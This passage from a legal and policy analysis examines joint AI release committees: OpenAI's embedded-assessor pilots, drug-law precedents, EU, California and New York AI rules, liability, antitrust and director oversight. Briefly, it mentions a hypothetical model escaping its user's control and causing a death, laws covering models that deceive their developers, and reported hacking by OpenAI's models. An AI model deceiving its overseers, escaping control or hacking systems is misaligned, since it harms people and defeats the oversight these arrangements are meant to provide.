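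US judges can also require the company that obtains an injunction to provide security in case the order proves wrongful. For a delay as costly as the two-week safety stop in the earlier example, a judge might ask for $70 million. Amazon or Microsoft could easily provide that, but a small distributor might have to abandon a sound objection.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI is trying out a dispute procedure with outside safety assessors rather than distributors. On September 12, 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors later that month, which include time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

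OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organizations. Its protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

In the six-week pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a disagreement about access, redactions or other conditions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and its Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and it must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment, and it will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

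Every step of this procedure ends with a decision inside OpenAI. An assessor may tolerate that, since it was invited in and can publish a complaint. A distributor with billions of dollars at stake is very unlikely to let its partner's directors decide a dispute between them. How firmly the directors would act is also in doubt. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early warning signs that OpenAI's nonprofit, whose board includes the committee, is exercising too little oversight. But the committee's advantage over an outside expert is that it oversees major releases and can act on what it learns.

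Critics have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cites protection against blind spots as a reason for outside assessment.

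OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI is also giving Transluce at least one internal model and the models' raw reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. But the assessors largely agree with the critics. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo has said the terms fall short of its standards for a credible assessment, and its head of research complained that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes reports.

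The rules on evidence would cause the most trouble in a dispute between companies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a test had been rushed, OpenAI could keep the remark out of Apollo's report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo could report that it had declined. A similar rule in a release dispute would let the developer exclude the best witness against it. An expert's finding can stay confidential, so the expert should be free to use anything employees say. If the developer refuses access to a person or a record, the expert should be allowed to assume that the evidence would have hurt the developer's case.

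A ban on payment does not prevent every conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a distributor might still object to an expert that its partner had recently tried to buy.

The pilots are also too long to start once a dispute has begun. Transluce's lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, while in the example above there were four weeks between the final tests and the release. An assessor already working inside the developer could answer much faster, but might have to judge tests that it had praised in an earlier report. The companies could avoid this by giving each dispute to an expert from the approved pool who had not assessed that model.

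## Legal duties that a joint committee cannot contract away

A contract between two companies can't cancel either one's legal duties. Drug law requires the companies it names to report harm and stop dangerous trials, whatever a joint committee decides. AI law now requires developers to disclose and manage risks, but mostly doesn't require them to halt a release.

### The law behind biotech committees

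Every drug trial has a sponsor, the company or institution that takes legal responsibility for it. In the United States, the sponsor must tell the FDA within 15 days about a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or within seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. If the sponsor determines that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, it must stop the affected trials within five working days.

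Once regulators approve a drug, the company authorized to sell it (the marketing authorization holder) takes on similar duties. In the European Union, the company must report serious suspected reactions within 15 days. It must also tell regulators anything new that might change their view of the drug's benefits and risks.

Companies can share this work, but under EU clinical trial rules a sponsor remains responsible for any task it delegates. Two companies can also act as co-sponsors and divide the duties in a written contract, but both are responsible for any duty the contract leaves unassigned. AI developers and their commercial partners could adopt the same default for safety tasks that their contract doesn't assign.

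If a joint steering committee splits over whether three cases of liver failure justify stopping an American trial, the contract may give the chief executives 30 days to agree. But a sponsor that has already concluded that the risk is unreasonable must stop the trial within five working days, even if its partner votes to continue. The FDA can also put the trial on hold without either company's consent.

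Biotech committees seem to draw more of their force from the law in some decisions than in others. The arbitrators who upheld Biogen Idec's veto over Genentech were interpreting a contract, so the veto did not depend on drug law. Regulators mattered more when patients were in danger. Pressure from regulators halted the European trials of Elevidys and then its American shipments. Biogen Idec and Elan withdrew Tysabri voluntarily, but they had to report a death and a regulator was monitoring them.

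These are only the disputes that became public, and committees may have stopped other dangerous drugs. Even so, an AI company that copied a biotech committee's voting rules would be adopting a system that relies on someone other than the committee to stop the worst mistakes.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to drug law. It places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is usually the company that develops the model and first supplies it in the EU. Providers must document their models and give technical information to companies that build on them. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control over the model. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

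The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of $60 billion could therefore face a fine of up to $1.8 billion, which is large enough to influence a release decision.

A partner's release could put the developer in breach. Supplying a model to a distributor for sale in the EU can count as placing it on the market, so the developer's duties may begin before any customer sees a product. If the distributor then launches before the developer has finished its risk assessment, the developer may be held responsible for a launch it opposed. A licence that clearly excludes the EU would help, because a company that builds the model into a product there despite the exclusion can become the provider itself. An exclusion that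 lasts only until the committee approves the model is less certain to have the same effect.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a distributor that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than one third of the original training compute. Microsoft's screening rule uses the same fraction. Above that threshold, the law firm Slaughter and May notes, both companies may have to comply, but the distributor's duties cover only its modification. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, adds that further development by or on behalf of the original provider remains part of the same model. So if a joint committee asked the distributor to fine-tune a model to fix a fault, the developer might remain responsible for the result. The committee should record which company the work is for.

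Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories normally give the Commission's AI Office a report on an advanced model's risks by the time they release the model. They also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and make it easy for companies that use their models to pass on such reports. A developer could miss these deadlines if its distributor launches early or does not tell it about an incident.

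### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general has already created a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

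Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize each new model's catastrophic risks by the time they deploy it. Neither law requires the state to approve a model before release.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, treats a model as deployed once another company or person can use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Handing the weights to a distributor can therefore count as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. New York's definition is the same. A developer that delivers weights for review should state in writing that the distributor may only evaluate the model. Otherwise, the developer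 may have to publish a risk summary on the day of delivery.

That exception could leave a gap. Suppose a developer shares a model for evaluation and the distributor tests it on the public, as Microsoft did in India. The developer could argue that it had not deployed the model, and the distributor could argue that it had not trained it. The distributor might still have to report if it had trained another model above the threshold. The reporting duty applies when such a company deploys "a new frontier model" and does not specify whose.

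Fine-tuning could also make a distributor a developer under these state laws, which use a different test from the EU's. Suppose the original training took 9 × 10^25 operations and the distributor added 2 × 10^25. The addition is 22 percent of the original, below the EU's threshold for modifiers. But both state laws count the original training together with later fine-tuning, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds their threshold. Their wording leaves some doubt about whether this applies when different companies did the work.

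A developer has to report any critical safety incident involving its models, including one that occurs in a distributor's product. California allows 15 days from discovery. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from the time the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If a distributor tells the joint committee on Monday morning that a model escaped its user's control and caused a death, the developer learns of it through its members on the committee and has until Thursday morning to report it in New York, even if the committee doesn't meet until Friday.

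However, the definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply to the hacking by OpenAI's models. A contract that made distributors report only what the states require would miss such cases.

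Joint approval does not transfer these duties, and neither law lets a developer assign them to a partner. New York does let a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so a distributor's conduct could still matter in a lawsuit. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, but it has no such exception for contracts between companies.

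California bars frontier developers from making contracts, including confidentiality clauses, that stop employees responsible for critical risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. This protects the developer's members of a joint committee if their work fits the law's definition of such employees, but it protects the distributor's members only if the distributor is also a frontier developer.

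The state laws could also make a joint review more binding. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer promised in its framework not to launch any model without the joint body's approval, the attorney general could penalize it for bypassing the body, even if its partner did not object. The developer could still remove the promise, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

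This would be a modest deterrent, since $1 million is far less than the $50 million that an early launch earned in the previous example. Developers may also keep their frameworks vague to avoid making promises that a state can enforce. New York makes this harder by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. From 2028, Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits of large developers' compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could check whether a promised joint review took place.

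| Rules | Could a partner's release put the developer in breach? | Does joint approval shift responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the developer supplied the model for the EU market before meeting its duties | No, but a partner that retrains the model heavily gains duties of its own |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the developer signed the code and its risk report is late | No |
| California | Yes, if the developer supplied the model for use without a risk summary, or its framework covers partners' releases | No |
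| New York | As in California | No, but the developer can argue that its partner caused the harm |

### Liability for injuries in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People, but not businesses, can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless if a defect causes death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data.

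If a distributor sells a chatbot that contains a developer's model, the distributor is the manufacturer of the product and the developer makes a component. A defect in the model can make both liable for the full amount. If a court awards injured customers €10 million, they can collect all of it from either company. The companies' contract can't reduce what the customers receive. If it divides such losses equally, the company that paid can recover €5 million from the other, provided the other has the money. A large distributor therefore has a financial reason to review a small developer's model carefully.

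Joint approval can add to a developer's liability. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. But a change counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer consented to it, so a developer that approved a distributor's modified model would find it harder to blame the distributor alone.

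Staying out of the distributor's reviews, as a cautious lawyer might advise, would give the developer limited protection, because it could still be liable for a defect in the original model. It would also be bad for safety. Courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. Committee members should therefore assume, when writing their minutes, that an injured customer's lawyer may read them.

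### When the partners are rivals

Competition law generally prohibits rivals from coordinating their launches. A release committee of two rivals comes close to such coordination, because one company learns the other's plans and both may agree to a delay.

A safety purpose is not a complete defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Two AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making much the same argument. They would have a better case for delaying one model until it passed a particular test.

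Rivals can also break competition law by agreeing to be less safe than they could be. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although all three were able to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. A joint safety standard should therefore be a minimum that either company is free to exceed.

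| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Safety tests of the model under review | Plans for the next three models |
| Timing | The planned date of one release, given only to the reviewers | A shared calendar of both companies' launches |
| Delay | One model waits until it passes an agreed test | Both companies hold back competing models until June |
| Prices | No discussion | Expected prices, costs or customers |

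A right to block releases may also interest merger regulators, because it gives one company influence over another. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined this kind of influence in its decision on *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). UK law recognizes three levels of control, from lowest to highest: material influence over a company's commercial policy, the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal that gives a company any of these for the first time, or moves it to a higher level, if the businesses meet certain size tests.

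The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, was its largest investor and had rights over its technology. Still, OpenAI had found other investors and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. OpenAI had at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, although Microsoft acknowledged having had it since 2019. Because the level of control had not risen, the CMA had no power to review the partnership. It said this did not amount to finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

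The published decision, which omits confidential passages, doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board. But it says that a right to consent to a developer's commercial activities can contribute to material influence or control. It gives a veto as an example of influence, while control requires the ability to determine policy. A distributor that can only block a release is therefore less likely to have control than one that can also order a release. A veto could still give a new partner material influence for the first time, so the partner's lawyers should check for this before it signs.

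Companies can reduce these risks by limiting the committee's remit to the safety of particular releases. Its members should be safety staff who do not work on sales, pricing or product strategy. A competition lawyer should approve the agenda, attend meetings and stop any discussion of prices or future products. Executives outside the committee should receive only the verdict, the safety reasons for it and any conditions.

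Escalation to the chief executives is the hardest step to protect because they know their companies' prices and plans. A lawyer should attend those talks too, or the contract could send technical disputes straight to an independent expert. The equal-treatment rule for safety stops also needs care because it could lead two rivals to withdraw competing products together. An independent tester should apply the test so that the companies never negotiate over which products leave the market.

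### Why directors must still supervise

Delaware law governs OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google's parent company. It lets directors delegate a safety review, but they must make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks and must not knowingly ignore warnings. Shareholders who sue directors for failing to do this rarely win, because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

Two decisions from 2019 show what courts expect of directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell had killed three people, and the directors allegedly had no regular way of hearing about food safety. In a case about the drug company Clovis Oncology, directors allegedly received reports that the company was overstating a cancer drug's results and did nothing. Both courts let the shareholders' claims proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable.

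A joint review body can be part of the reporting system that directors need, but only if its findings reach them. OpenAI's directors learned of the test in India from an employee's chance remark. The joint body should report every refusal, dissent and bypassed review directly to the board. If directors have other evidence that a model is dangerous, the joint body's approval doesn't excuse them from acting on it.

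Directors' powers also limit what a company can sensibly promise its partner. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that its Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI can also let a joint board block a model, but it should not promise Microsoft that it will release every model the board approves, because its own committee might have to stop one.
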